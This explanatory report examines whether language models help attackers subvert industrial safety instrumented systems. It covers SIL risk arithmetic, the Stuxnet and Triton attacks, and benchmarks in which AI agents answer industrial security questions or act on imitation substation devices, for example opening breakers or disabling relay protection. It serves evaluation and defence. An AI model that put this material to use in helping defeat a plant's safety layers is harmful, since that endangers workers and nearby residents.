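# Measuring whether language models help attackers subvert industrial safety systems

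## Industrial safety systems and what an evaluation would measure

Refineries, chemical plants, fuel depots and pipelines handle materials that can explode, burn or poison people. Many of these sites have two sets of computers connected to the same equipment. One runs the process from minute to minute. The other, the safety system, monitors for dangerous conditions and shuts the process down if one appears. Anyone trying to cause an industrial disaster through a cyberattack would usually have to deal with both.

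Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write software, operate other programs and work through long technical tasks with little supervision. Whether they also make it easier to defeat a plant's safety system is a narrower question than whether they help with hacking in general. It is also harder to test, partly because several different events at a plant can be called a "successful attack".

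### How a plant runs

Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office IT. The basic unit of OT is the control loop, which the US standards agency NIST describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator such as a valve or motor adjusts the process accordingly. When a pipeline fills a storage tank with petrol, for example, a gauge reads the level, the controller compares it with the level the staff want, and the inlet valve closes as the petrol nears that level.

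The controller in such a loop is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeats a short cycle for years, reading the sensors, running its stored logic and sending commands to the pumps, valves and motors. Operators rarely deal with the PLC directly and instead use screens that show levels, temperatures and alarms, where they can change targets or take over by hand. When equipment is spread over a wide area, as in pipelines, water networks and power grids, the software behind those screens is a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. It collects readings from many remote controllers, perhaps every few seconds or once a minute, and sends new targets back. A single-site facility, such as a refinery or chemical plant, more often has a distributed control system, which does a similar job over shorter distances.

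All of this exists to make the process run well. It also prevents many accidents by keeping levels and pressures within their normal ranges, but safety engineers give it limited credit for that.

### The separate safety layer

A safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, its own controller and its own final devices, usually valves or switches that can stop the process. On the petrol tank, it might consist of a second level switch mounted above the normal filling height, a safety controller, and a shut-off valve on the inlet pipe. When petrol reaches the switch, the safety controller closes the valve. This automatic shutdown is called a trip. Each chain from sensor to valve that guards against a particular danger is called a safety instrumented function, and one SIS may carry out many of them.

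A safety controller resembles a programmable logic controller (PLC) but is designed with more attention to failing predictably. According to *HatMan*, a report from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, safety controllers often have several main processors, circuits that diagnose their own anomalies, and close checking of inputs and outputs. The actions they trigger depend on the industrial process. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes passive actions, such as isolating equipment or cutting its power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling, which need power and working machinery to reach and maintain a safe state.

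Engineers want this layer to be independent of the ordinary control system because that system can itself create danger. If the gauge on the tank sticks at a low reading, the PLC keeps the inlet open, since the measured level never reaches the target. A safety function that relied on the same gauge would fail at the same time. This is called common cause failure. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), a reprint of the 2003 edition of the international standard IEC 61511, gives the less obvious example of material that plugs a relief valve and might also plug the safety system's sensors. HSE's remedies include physical separation and different technology for different protections. HSE also lists shared maintenance procedures and shared staff among the things that can make two systems less independent.

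According to NIST, designers historically kept the SIS physically and logically separate from the rest of the control system, with no connection between them. Some newer products combine control and safety, or at least let the safety system pass information to the control system. This is useful because operators want to see what the safety sensors are reading. IEC 61511 allows the exchange of operating information as long as it does not compromise the safety functions.

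Many of the remaining protections have no computer in them. The first is the design of the process, because a smaller vessel of a hazardous chemical can do less harm. A relief valve on pressurized equipment opens mechanically when the pressure gets too high. A dike (called a bund in Britain) around a tank holds whatever spills. People are also a layer, since an operator can respond to an alarm and emergency crews can evacuate the area. IEC 61511 defines a protection layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation, and the SIS is one of several.

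Plants differ in how many layers of protection they have. HSE's *Safety instrumented systems for the overpressure protection of pipeline risers* covers offshore pipework that cannot withstand the highest pressure a fault might produce and has either no mechanical relief device or one that may be inadequate. For onshore sites, HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* calls for companies to spread safety functions over suitable layers, and for particular attention to any site that relies on an SIS alone. Disabling the same safety function could therefore matter a great deal at one plant and little at another, which is a problem for any test that reports a single score.

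### Putting a number on protection

Safety engineers rate a function by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails to act when needed. A demand is any event that requires the function to act, such as petrol rising past the safe level. The probability covers the whole chain, because even a controller that works perfectly can't stop the flow if the valve is stuck.

Much of that probability comes from faults that nobody has noticed. Suppose a device develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and technicians test it once a year. Each fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average. The device is out of action for half a year in every hundred, which gives a failure probability of 0.005. Testing twice as often would halve this probability.

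IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries, sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The table gives the band for each level for functions that act only on demand. The last column applies these bands to a plant where a dangerous demand arises once in 10 years and no other safeguard is in place.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Average time between unprotected events |
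|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 years |

SIL 4 is rare in the process industries. Under IEC 61511, designers should avoid needing it where they reasonably can, because that level of performance is hard to achieve and maintain.

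The last column comes from multiplying the yearly rate of demands by the probability that every protection fails together, which gives the expected number of hazardous events per year. Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) derive the general form in *Cyber LOPA*. For a SIL 2 function with a failure probability of 0.005 and a demand once in 10 years, the result is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 events a year, or one in 2,000 years. A demand rate of this size is realistic. Under IEC 61511, designers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 0.00001 times an hour, or about once in 11 years.

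Disabling the function raises its failure probability to 1 and returns the rate of unprotected events to once in 10 years, a 200-fold increase. If demands arrive at random, the chance of at least one such event over a 20-year plant life rises from about 1% to about 86%.

Other layers of protection make accidents less frequent, even when the SIS is disabled. HSE puts the typical chance that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm at 1 in 10, or 1 in 100 at best with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If we add a typical operator to the example and assume that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the state of the SIS, the plant has an accident once in 20,000 years with the SIS working and once in 100 years with it disabled. Disabling the SIS still makes accidents 200 times as frequent.

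### Why the numbers do not cover attacks

All these figures describe faults. Tantawy and colleagues note that traditional risk assessment counts only physical failures, and the figures depend on that restriction in two ways.

The statistics apply only to failures that happen at random. IEC 61511 distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear and similar processes at predictable average rates, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause such as a mistake in the specification or the software. Engineers can quantify only the random failures, because the events that lead to systematic ones are too hard to predict. A deliberate attack is more like a systematic failure, because it has a definite cause, it can affect every identical component at once, and its rate cannot be estimated from records of past wear. NIST similarly notes that the redundancy built into SCADA systems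 may not be a sufficient defence against a malicious attack.

Multiplying the two failure probabilities in the operator example also assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more likely. Tantawy and colleagues accept this assumption for physical faults, because industry separates the hardware so thoroughly, but reject it for attacks where a data connection joins the control and safety systems. As an invented example, suppose an intruder has a 1 in 100 chance each year of compromising the control system, and the same chance of compromising the safety system. If the two were independent, the chance of both being compromised in the same year would be 1 in 10,000. If half of all control system compromises led to compromise of the safety system, the chance would be 1 in 200, which is 50 times higher.

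Tantawy and colleagues propose to repair the method by adding the probability of a successful attack to the calculation. The mathematics is sound, but the probability would come from a security assessment that combines expert analysis with test intrusions, and it would be far less reliable than a failure rate for valves. It would also go out of date whenever attackers improved, and a language model could help them improve.

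A SIL rating is therefore a poor guide to how hard a safety function is to subvert. A disabled SIL 3 function gives no more protection than a disabled SIL 1 function.

### Three outcomes

Interference with a safety system can cause a needless shutdown, silently disable a protection, or lead to an accident. Reports of attacks and of AI tests do not always distinguish between these outcomes.

Engineers call a needless shutdown a spurious trip. IEC 61511 classes the fault that causes it as a safe failure, because the process ends up in the state the safety system would have put it in during an emergency. A spurious trip can still be expensive, and in some industries it can cause harm outside the plant. For example, NIST describes how the sudden loss of a large generating unit could set off cascading failures across a power grid.

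The plant keeps running normally after a silent failure because the safety system does not run the process, but one of the plant's protections is gone. The US government's report on Triton, malicious software that attackers put on a refinery's safety system in 2017, states that "a degraded safety system will not cause a correctly functioning process to misbehave", as quoted by SecurityWeek. If dangerous conditions that need the lost protection arise by accident an average of once in 10 years, there is less than a 1% chance that one will occur during a month without it. But an intruder who also controls the ordinary process may be able to cause one, and the same report warns of physical harm if both systems are degraded at once.

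A disaster occurs only if a protection fails to act when the process is in a state that requires it. Other layers, such as a relief valve or an alert operator, must also fail or be missing. The exception is a safety function that controls the process continuously, because its failure can create the hazard without any further fault. IEC 61511 describes such systems as rare in the process industries.

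The combination arose by accident in the Buncefield explosion in England. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at an oil storage depot north of London. According to the official account, the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, the tank had a gauge for staff to monitor and an independent high-level switch that was meant to stop the filling automatically. The gauge had stuck, as it had repeatedly since being serviced that August, and the switch was inoperable, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011). Either fault alone might not have caused an accident, but with both present, a large amount of petrol overflowed and formed a vapour cloud. The explosions and fire killed nobody. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, they injured over 40 people and destroyed most of the site, and the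 courts later convicted five companies.

In the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, US prosecutors allege that the makers of the Triton malware wanted a refinery's protections to stop working while everything looked normal, but a fault led the safety system to order two emergency shutdowns. The attackers had reached the safety system and altered its behaviour, but the plant still ended up in a safe state. A test of language models that awarded a point for "affecting the safety controller" would score such a run as a success.

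### Capability and uplift

Tests of AI models tend to measure one of two things. Capability is what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance, with good tools, well-written instructions and a generous computing budget. Uplift is how much more likely, faster or cheaper an attacker's success becomes with the model than with the other means available, which include manuals, search engines, existing software and hired experts. For the likelihood of success it can be written as a difference:

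uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with other means only)

If 2 in 100 teams of a certain skill would succeed without a model and 6 in 100 would succeed with one, the uplift is 4 percentage points, or a threefold increase. Both figures are worth reporting, because a tiny chance may still be tiny after it triples. Uplift also depends on what the attacker can already do. Given a novice and a state intelligence service, the same model may help one a lot and the other not at all.

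A model's capability does not determine how much uplift it gives an attacker. A model that can write a correct control program in seconds might give almost no uplift to a team that already includes a control engineer. Another model might fail every time it works alone, but explain an unfamiliar safety controller well enough to save a human attacker months of study. Most published tests measure capability, since that requires only a model and a task. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and such a trial raises further problems when the task is to attack a safety system.

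An attack on a protected plant also has parts, and a model may help with some and not with others. As a rough sketch, the chance of a disaster is the product of three probabilities:

P(disaster) = a × s × d

Here a is the chance that an intruder gains control of the ordinary process, s is the chance that the safety function then fails silently, and d is the chance that, given both, a dangerous condition develops and no other layer of protection stops it. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 10%, s is 1% and d is 10%. The chance of disaster is then 1 in 10,000. A model that raised only a, to 40%, would increase that chance to 4 in 10,000, while one that raised only s, to 20%, would increase it to 20 in 10,000.

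Help with the early steps therefore matters, and evidence about ordinary hacking is relevant. But the effect of such help is limited. In this example, even a perfect intruder, with a at 100%, makes a disaster only ten times as likely, because the safety layer still works 99 times in 100. If that layer is the main obstacle, help in getting past it could increase the risk most.

The evidence needs to show whether a model helps attackers subvert the safety layer itself or only complete the steps before it. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is realistic in many respects but does not answer this question. They connected AI agents to real industrial controllers and distinguished commands that the controller merely accepted from harmful conditions that lasted. This step from computer access to physical effect made the Stuxnet attack so consequential. But the protections they tested were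 part of the ordinary controller's own program. They describe no separate safety system, and they did not study how operators would respond or whether equipment would break. In the terms of the sketch, their experiment bears on a and part of d but does not measure s.

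## What Stuxnet and Triton required of their makers

How much a language model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker would otherwise lack. Two attacks that predate capable language models give some idea of what that might be. Stuxnet was malicious software (malware) that interfered with uranium centrifuges in Iran. Triton, also known as Trisis or HatMan, reached the safety controllers of a Saudi refinery. Investigators have published a great deal about the code used in both attacks, but much less about the people and money behind it.

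### Stuxnet

Iran's Natanz plant enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. The machines were an old European design and broke down often. To cope, Iran installed an unusual protection system that isolated failing centrifuges and relieved the resulting build-up of pressure, so that the others could keep running.

Control system specialist Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes two versions of Stuxnet. The earlier one interfered with this protection system. An unidentified person submitted a sample to a public virus-checking service in 2007, but nobody recognised it as malware for another six years. The later version left the protection system alone and changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors. It was much simpler, and its makers took less care to hide it. The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda found it in June 2010. By the end of September,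 according to the security company Symantec, it had infected more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran.

Langner uses the term "safety system" only for equipment that prevents harm to people or the environment. The system at Natanz mainly protected machines and production, so Stuxnet was not quite an attack on a safety instrumented system (SIS). It was close to one, because the makers of the earlier version set out to subvert a protective layer while the plant appeared to run normally.

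It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did. It is widely said to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but centrifuges also fail in ordinary use. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports that officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. By Langner's account, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010, so up to 400 a year could have failed without any attack. Iran also had about 5,000 in stock, and its production of enriched uranium rose significantly in the winter of 2009–10. Langner accepts that the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause. He still estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by two years, but this must be largely a matter of judgement because the number of broken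 machines is so uncertain.

Neither the United States nor Israel has openly admitted responsibility for Stuxnet. The main public evidence is journalism, above all David Sanger's June 2012 report in the *New York Times* that it was part of a joint operation called Olympic Games. Langner thinks Sanger found perhaps five to ten senior officials who were eager to talk about it.

### Triton

US prosecutors have not named the refinery in the Triton case. The British government placed it in Saudi Arabia, according to Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged Targeting US Nuclear Plant, Saudi Oil Refinery*. Journalists at E&E News, an energy news outlet, identified it as Petro Rabigh, a large refining and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea coast. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) uses the same name. The company has never confirmed this.

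In early June 2017 one of the plant's safety controllers triggered a shutdown for no obvious reason. Specialists from Schneider Electric, which made the controller, tested it on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after seven days. The intruders kept their access for another two months. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, safety controllers shut down part of the complex again, although control room staff saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the engineers widened their search and noticed unexpected traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, which led to the investigation that uncovered Triton.

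Nothing at the plant broke. The second outage lasted 10 days and cost about $938,000 in revenue, according to Idaho National Laboratory. That figure is hard to believe because E&E News puts the company's annual sales at more than $9 billion, or roughly $1 million an hour. Either very little of the complex stopped, or the estimate leaves out most of the loss.

Accounts also differ on whether the attackers meant to cause the August shutdown. Idaho National Laboratory writes that they "triggered" the malware. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in Triton produced an anomaly that the controllers detected, and prosecutors also describe a fault. *Cyber Attack Highlights Risks to Industrial Control Systems* quotes FireEye, the security firm the refinery hired to investigate, as having "moderate confidence"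 that the attackers stopped the plant by mistake while developing a way to cause physical damage. A mistake is more likely, because the shutdown ended the attackers' secrecy with no obvious benefit to them.

Iran was the first suspect, because a group that analysts link to its government had also probed the company's network. In October 2018 FireEye instead named a Russian state research institute in Moscow, abbreviated TsNIIKhM or CNIIHM. FireEye was highly confident that the institute was involved, partly because it had traced activity by the attackers to an internet address at the institute. It had no specific evidence that the institute had built Triton, but inferred that it had from the expertise of the staff.

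On 23 October 2020 the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2020) sanctioned the institute, alleging that it was responsible for "building customized tools that enabled the attack", as Raphael Satter of Reuters reported. In March 2022 the Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. Prosecutors also accuse him and unnamed others of trying unsuccessfully to break into a US refinery company in 2018. The sanctions did not require a trial, and the charges are still allegations. Even so, the public case against the institute is stronger than anything published about who made Stuxnet.

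### Five scarce inputs

A team attempting an attack like these needs at least five things that are hard to get.

| Input | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Access | Reaching the plant's networks, and then the equipment that matters |
| Controller expertise | Knowing a particular controller well enough to change its behaviour reliably |
| Process knowledge | Knowing what the plant does physically, what would make it dangerous and which other protections remain |
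| Rehearsal | Trying the attack on similar equipment, ideally with a realistic process attached |
| Staying unnoticed | Keeping the intrusion hidden for as long as the rest of the work takes |

Time, staff and money help with all of these, but estimates of them are mostly guesses. Symantec's analysts suggested in 2010 that Stuxnet might have taken five to ten core developers about six months, not counting managers and testers. They later found the earlier version, in use by November 2007, and evidence of development as far back as 2005, so the 2010 estimate is probably too low for the whole campaign.

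There is no comparable number for Triton. Andrew Kling, a director at Schneider Electric, said the attackers had "unlimited resources", but a manufacturer has an obvious interest in making the people who broke into its product seem exceptional. FireEye told its customers that several teams at the institute were possibly involved, mainly because it thought such an operation would need them. The indictment names one man. The length of the operation is also uncertain. Prosecutors date the first break-in to May 2017, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the attackers had been in the office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. Neither figure includes the time spent writing the malware.

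Both groups gained access to their targets, but this may have taken very different amounts of effort. Langner lists infiltration among the parts of Stuxnet that required a state's resources, since Natanz was a secret and guarded site. E&E News traces the Triton attackers' first foothold at the refinery to an ordinary configuration mistake. They still had to get from the office network through the operational technology (OT) to the safety system, but according to Jeffries and colleagues, the refinery had not properly separated that system from the rest. At a plant with better separation, access might have been the hardest part.

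The evidence is firmest for controller expertise, because analysts can read it directly from the code. Triton's makers designed it for one model of safety controller running a narrow range of software versions. They also had to keep learning about the controller during the attack. According to prosecutors, as summarised by Dark Reading, the attackers studied the refinery's safety system at length before installing an early version of Triton, which led to an emergency shutdown within minutes. Several weeks later they installed a version customised for that controller model, and it ran for hours before the second shutdown. If the attribution is right, the attackers made mistakes with the controller both times despite having the backing of a military research institute.

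**Process knowledge.** Langner argues that Stuxnet's makers needed a detailed understanding of how Natanz was designed and run, and that they could not have got this just by studying its computers and network traffic. His inference is strong, since the code matched the way Iran had arranged its centrifuges and valves. There is much less evidence of what Triton's makers knew. Dark Reading reports that prosecutors allege the attackers knew how to interfere with the shutdown procedures in a way that would cause a catastrophic failure. E&E News reports that investigators also concluded that the attackers had breached the ordinary control system. But the malware acted only on the safety controllers, and nothing public shows a worked-out plan for making the refinery dangerous.

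Langner infers that Stuxnet's makers must have tested it on a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas. He reasons that the attack was too complicated to succeed untested, and that centrifuges behave quite differently when empty. He argues from engineering and does not identify a test site. His argument is persuasive about what a careful team would do, but a less careful team might have gone ahead without such tests.

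According to Idaho National Laboratory, the attackers tested programs several times inside the refinery's own network between the two shutdowns. Whatever rehearsal they had done elsewhere did not prepare them for the conditions at the plant. Jeffries and colleagues note that researchers have since confirmed Triton's capability in test environments. An attack that failed twice on site can therefore work in a laboratory, which is a reason for caution about results from laboratories alone.

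**Staying unnoticed.** Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. He gives no total, so this is only an expert's guess, but it fits the design of the earlier version, whose makers wanted the damage to look like unreliable equipment. Triton's makers had some luck. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 observable signs of the intrusion before the August shutdown and judged 14 of them relatively likely to be noticed. The laboratory had the benefit of hindsight, though, and engineers at the time investigated an obvious trip in June and still concluded that the cause was mechanical.

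The five inputs depend on information to different degrees. An attacker can get much of the controller expertise and process knowledge by reading and asking questions, where the documents exist. Rehearsal also requires equipment or a very good simulation. Gaining access and staying unnoticed require skilled work inside someone else's network, often over months. A model that answers questions well might therefore supply some of the expertise and process knowledge but little else, while a model that can operate computers by itself might contribute to all five inputs.

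### What two cases can show

Stuxnet and Triton show what was enough to get as far as their makers did, but not the minimum needed. A state has the resources to be thorough, and some of the effort may have gone into things that another attacker would do without. According to Jeffries and colleagues, analysts first suspected a state in the Triton case partly because the malware looked so expensive to develop, so it would be circular to use that suspicion as evidence that only states can afford such an attack. The later attribution had other support, such as the internet address in Moscow.

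In 2013, Langner was convinced that imitators would need much less than Stuxnet's makers did. Most power stations and chemical plants use standard control products in similar arrangements, so an engineer who knows one site knows a good deal about others. Attackers who don't mind being discovered can skip the work of hiding. Once specialists work out a method, they can build it into software for less skilled people to use, much as some people now fear that language models will spread expertise. Langner admitted that he could not explain why nobody had yet done it.

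Both cases are also public only because something went wrong for the attackers or because they became less careful. Analysts recognised the early version of Stuxnet as malware only by using what they had learned from the later, more conspicuous one. If the refinery had not shut down again in August, its June shutdown might still be recorded as a mechanical fault. Other attempts have presumably left no public trace, either because the attackers gave up early or because the victim mistook a successful attack for a breakdown. Such attacks look easier than they are when failures are missing from the public record, and rarer when successes are. Nobody can work out a success rate without knowing how many of each there have been.

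We have the least evidence about the step that matters most here, the silent failure of a safety function. Both known shutdowns at the refinery were trips, so the safety system worked each time. That is reassuring, but with only two attempts, both would fail one time in four even if each had an even chance of success. The attackers also had a chance to learn from the June attempt before they tried again in August. After the second failure, according to the FBI, they came back to look for records of how the refinery had responded. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* describes FireEye's April 2019 report that the same group had broken into a second critical infrastructure facility.

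Analysts disagree about how bad a silent failure at the refinery could have been. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the industrial security firm Dragos believes the way the attackers targeted the controllers could have led to major damage and deaths. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* points to the mechanical protections that would have limited the damage. Both views are reasonable, and choosing between them would require details of the refinery's other safeguards that are not public.

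More recent attacks have been cruder and more widespread. On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million people. They damaged controllers at the farms and cut off remote communication with them, but the farms kept generating electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (January 2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. In August 2026 the team disclosed another attack from December 2025, on a smaller heat and power plant supplying 50,000 residents. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, according to the *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), but the operators responded quickly and customers kept their heating.

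CERT Polska links the December campaign to a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security firms ESET and Dragos attribute it with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). In either case, the attack on the farms resembles what Langner expected, with many similar targets hit at once and little effort to disguise the damage. Disabling a controller takes far less process knowledge than making it run a plant dangerously, but it may also achieve little. The attack did not stop the turbines, and according to CERT Polska's analysis, the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

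## Knowledge tests and single tasks

The makers of Stuxnet and Triton needed controller expertise and process knowledge, and a language model might supply some of both by answering questions. Researchers have tested models' knowledge with exam questions and given them short practical tasks on imitation industrial equipment. These tests are cheap to run and easy to score, but very few involve safety systems.

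### Certification questions

Tests of industrial security knowledge go back at least to *SECURE* (Bhusal, Blakely and Rastogi, 2024), which has six sets of questions built around industrial control systems. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) based the more recent *CyberCertBench* on certification exams for security professionals. They collected questions from websites where candidates share them, removed duplicates and checked the answers by hand. They then gave the questions to 45 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025).

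Every question is multiple choice, and a model gets credit only if it picks all the correct options and no wrong ones. The researchers used 80%, a typical pass mark for such exams, as the human benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models on the four sets of certification questions.

| Model | Released | General networking (200 questions) | Industrial security concepts (43) | Industrial security standard (53) | One vendor's security products (141) |
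|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mid-2024 | 86.5 | 83.7 | 81.1 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 91.5 | 86.0 | 73.6 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 86.5 | 83.7 | 77.4 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.5 | 88.4 | 69.8 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 64.0 | 74.4 | 32.1 | 40.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 89.5 | 76.7 | 73.6 | 62.4 |

Many of the leading models passed the question set on industrial concepts, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher on it than on general networking, so industrial subjects were not difficult in themselves. Scores were lower on questions about the exact terms of ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for securing industrial control systems, and about the details of one company's products. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the set on the standards. No model came close to passing the set on the company's products, where the best score was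 62.4%.

Keppler and colleagues write that performance "collapses" on the standard, which is too strong a claim for a test of 53 questions. Passing required 43 correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 43 and Kimi K2 got 41. With so few questions, chance alone could move a score by about 12 percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the leading models. The result for the vendor's products is more reliable, because that question set is larger and the best model missed the pass mark by almost 18 points.

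The way the researchers found their questions could bias the scores in either direction. Candidates tend to share questions they found hard or surprising, which would make the test harder than a real exam. But the questions were freely available online, so some models may have been trained on them.

A model could do badly on questions about ISA/IEC 62443 and still be useful to an attacker. Some of the hardest questions are about terminology, such as which activities belong to which phase of the standard's security lifecycle. The weakness on vendor details matters more, because Triton's makers had to know one safety controller very well. However, an attacker could give a model the manuals, while the models in this test were given only five example questions before each real one and could not look anything up.

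The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, tests models on questions from those companies' work. Web search improves the answers only slightly, according to EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*. Models do worse when they have to write a short answer than when they can choose from a list. In EPRI's first results, accuracy on open-ended questions could fall below 50%, the American Public Power Association reported. Multiple-choice scores therefore probably overstate what a model could tell someone who asked it for help.

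There is little evidence on how much language models know about safety systems in particular. Pro2Future, an Austrian research centre, reported in 2025 that an AI assistant had passed an official functional safety exam with 70% of its answers correct. Pro2Future lists mainly machinery standards, whereas process plants use IEC 61511. Someone who knows what a safety standard requires may still not know how a particular manufacturer's safety controller behaves.

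### Tasks in a digital substation

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026), which shares two authors with CyberCertBench, tests models' practical skills on 81 tasks from digital substations. A substation switches power lines and changes the voltage between parts of a grid, and in a digital one the devices exchange data over a network. Some of these devices are protection relays, which measure the current and open a circuit breaker when they detect a fault. Like a safety function, a relay intervenes only when something dangerous happens, and it is the closest thing in the benchmark to a safety instrumented system.

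There are three types of task:

- In 30 tasks, the model reads configuration files taken from real hardware, for example to count the protection functions in a relay or spot an unauthorised change between two versions.
- In another 30, it examines recorded network traffic, for example to work out which device sent an unusual message.
- In the remaining 21, it acts on a live virtual machine that imitates a substation device. It might have to take an inventory of the device, open a circuit breaker or change a relay's protection setting.

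For tasks on the files and recordings, a program compared the model's answer with the known answer. For tasks that required changing the live device, the program checked the device's internal state, so a claim of success alone earned no points. Some tasks combined both checks and gave partial credit.

Keppler and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano (August 2025), GPT-5.1 (November 2025), and two Chinese models from early 2026, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5. In the June 2026 version of their paper, GPT-5.1 scored 86.4% overall. Qwen3.5, GPT-5 mini and MiniMax M2.5 scored between 74.9% and 76.6%, and GPT-5 nano scored 43.3%.

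These averages hide the large effect of giving the models specialised tools. In one condition, the models relied almost entirely on typing general-purpose commands. In the other, they also had functions, built for the benchmark, that handled the details of communicating with substation equipment and returned neatly organised results. The table shows the scores without and with these functions, in per cent.

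| Model | Configuration files | Network traffic | Live device |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7 → 94.7 | 85.0 → 93.3 | 60.1 → 98.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5 → 96.9 | 90.0 → 86.7 | 25.5 → 82.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4 → 97.4 | 75.0 → 86.7 | 31.2 → 82.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3 → 96.1 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 48.3 → 76.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7 → 79.1 | 23.3 → 33.3 | 39.9 → 57.2 |

On the live device, the average score of the five models rose from 41% to 79%. The gains were much smaller for configuration files (78% to 93%) and network traffic (70% to 77%). Keppler and colleagues report an overall increase from 58.1% to 77.8%, while the average of the combined scores in their table rises from 65% to 83%. They do not explain the discrepancy, but the gain is 18 to 20 points either way.

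Without the tools, GPT-5 nano beat both Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 on the live device, even though it was by far the weakest model on files and traffic. With the tools, it scored about 25 points below them. Some of this could be chance, since there were only 21 live tasks, but Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 each gained more than 50 points. Their low scores without the tools must have come largely from the lack of a convenient way to work with the equipment. A tester who ran only that condition would have reported that Qwen3.5 fails about three in four live tasks, when it can complete about four in five with the tools.

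This matters for judging risk because attackers can make tools too. But the higher score is not all due to the model, because specialists in substation equipment designed the functions. An attacker without such a specialist would have to get similar tools from someone else or have a model write them. Newer models may not need such tools. In August 2026, Zhou and colleagues found that missing specialist knowledge slowed AI agents working on real controllers but did not stop them.

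The researchers also used little time and money on each attempt. The median run lasted between 25 and 65 seconds, depending on the model, and cost at most about three cents. Real attackers could let a model work for hours. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and such short runs may not achieve it, so even the higher scores may be too low.

Keppler and colleagues found that in live work the agents were good at exploring a device but then often tried to change read-only values. Some got stuck in loops when the equipment returned unfamiliar data or failed without an error message. The researchers report low success on the tasks with the greatest impact, including one that disables a relay's protection. That low success must mostly reflect the weaker models and the runs without tools, since GPT-5.1 scored 98.1% with the tools.

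Even a perfect score would be little evidence of what an agent could do at a real substation. The agents began with access to the device, which was a software imitation that contained none of the manufacturer's code and controlled no physical equipment. If an agent changed a relay's setting, the program recorded a success without checking whether the change would have left a dangerous fault uncleared. There were also no operators who might have noticed the change and reversed it.

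### An AI entry in a security contest

The security firm Dragos runs an annual contest in which teams solve puzzles about attacks on industrial systems. In October 2025 the Spanish company Alias Robotics entered an AI system called CAI, which ran mainly on the company's own model, alias1. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) reports that the system solved 32 of 34 challenges, briefly held first place after seven hours and finished sixth.

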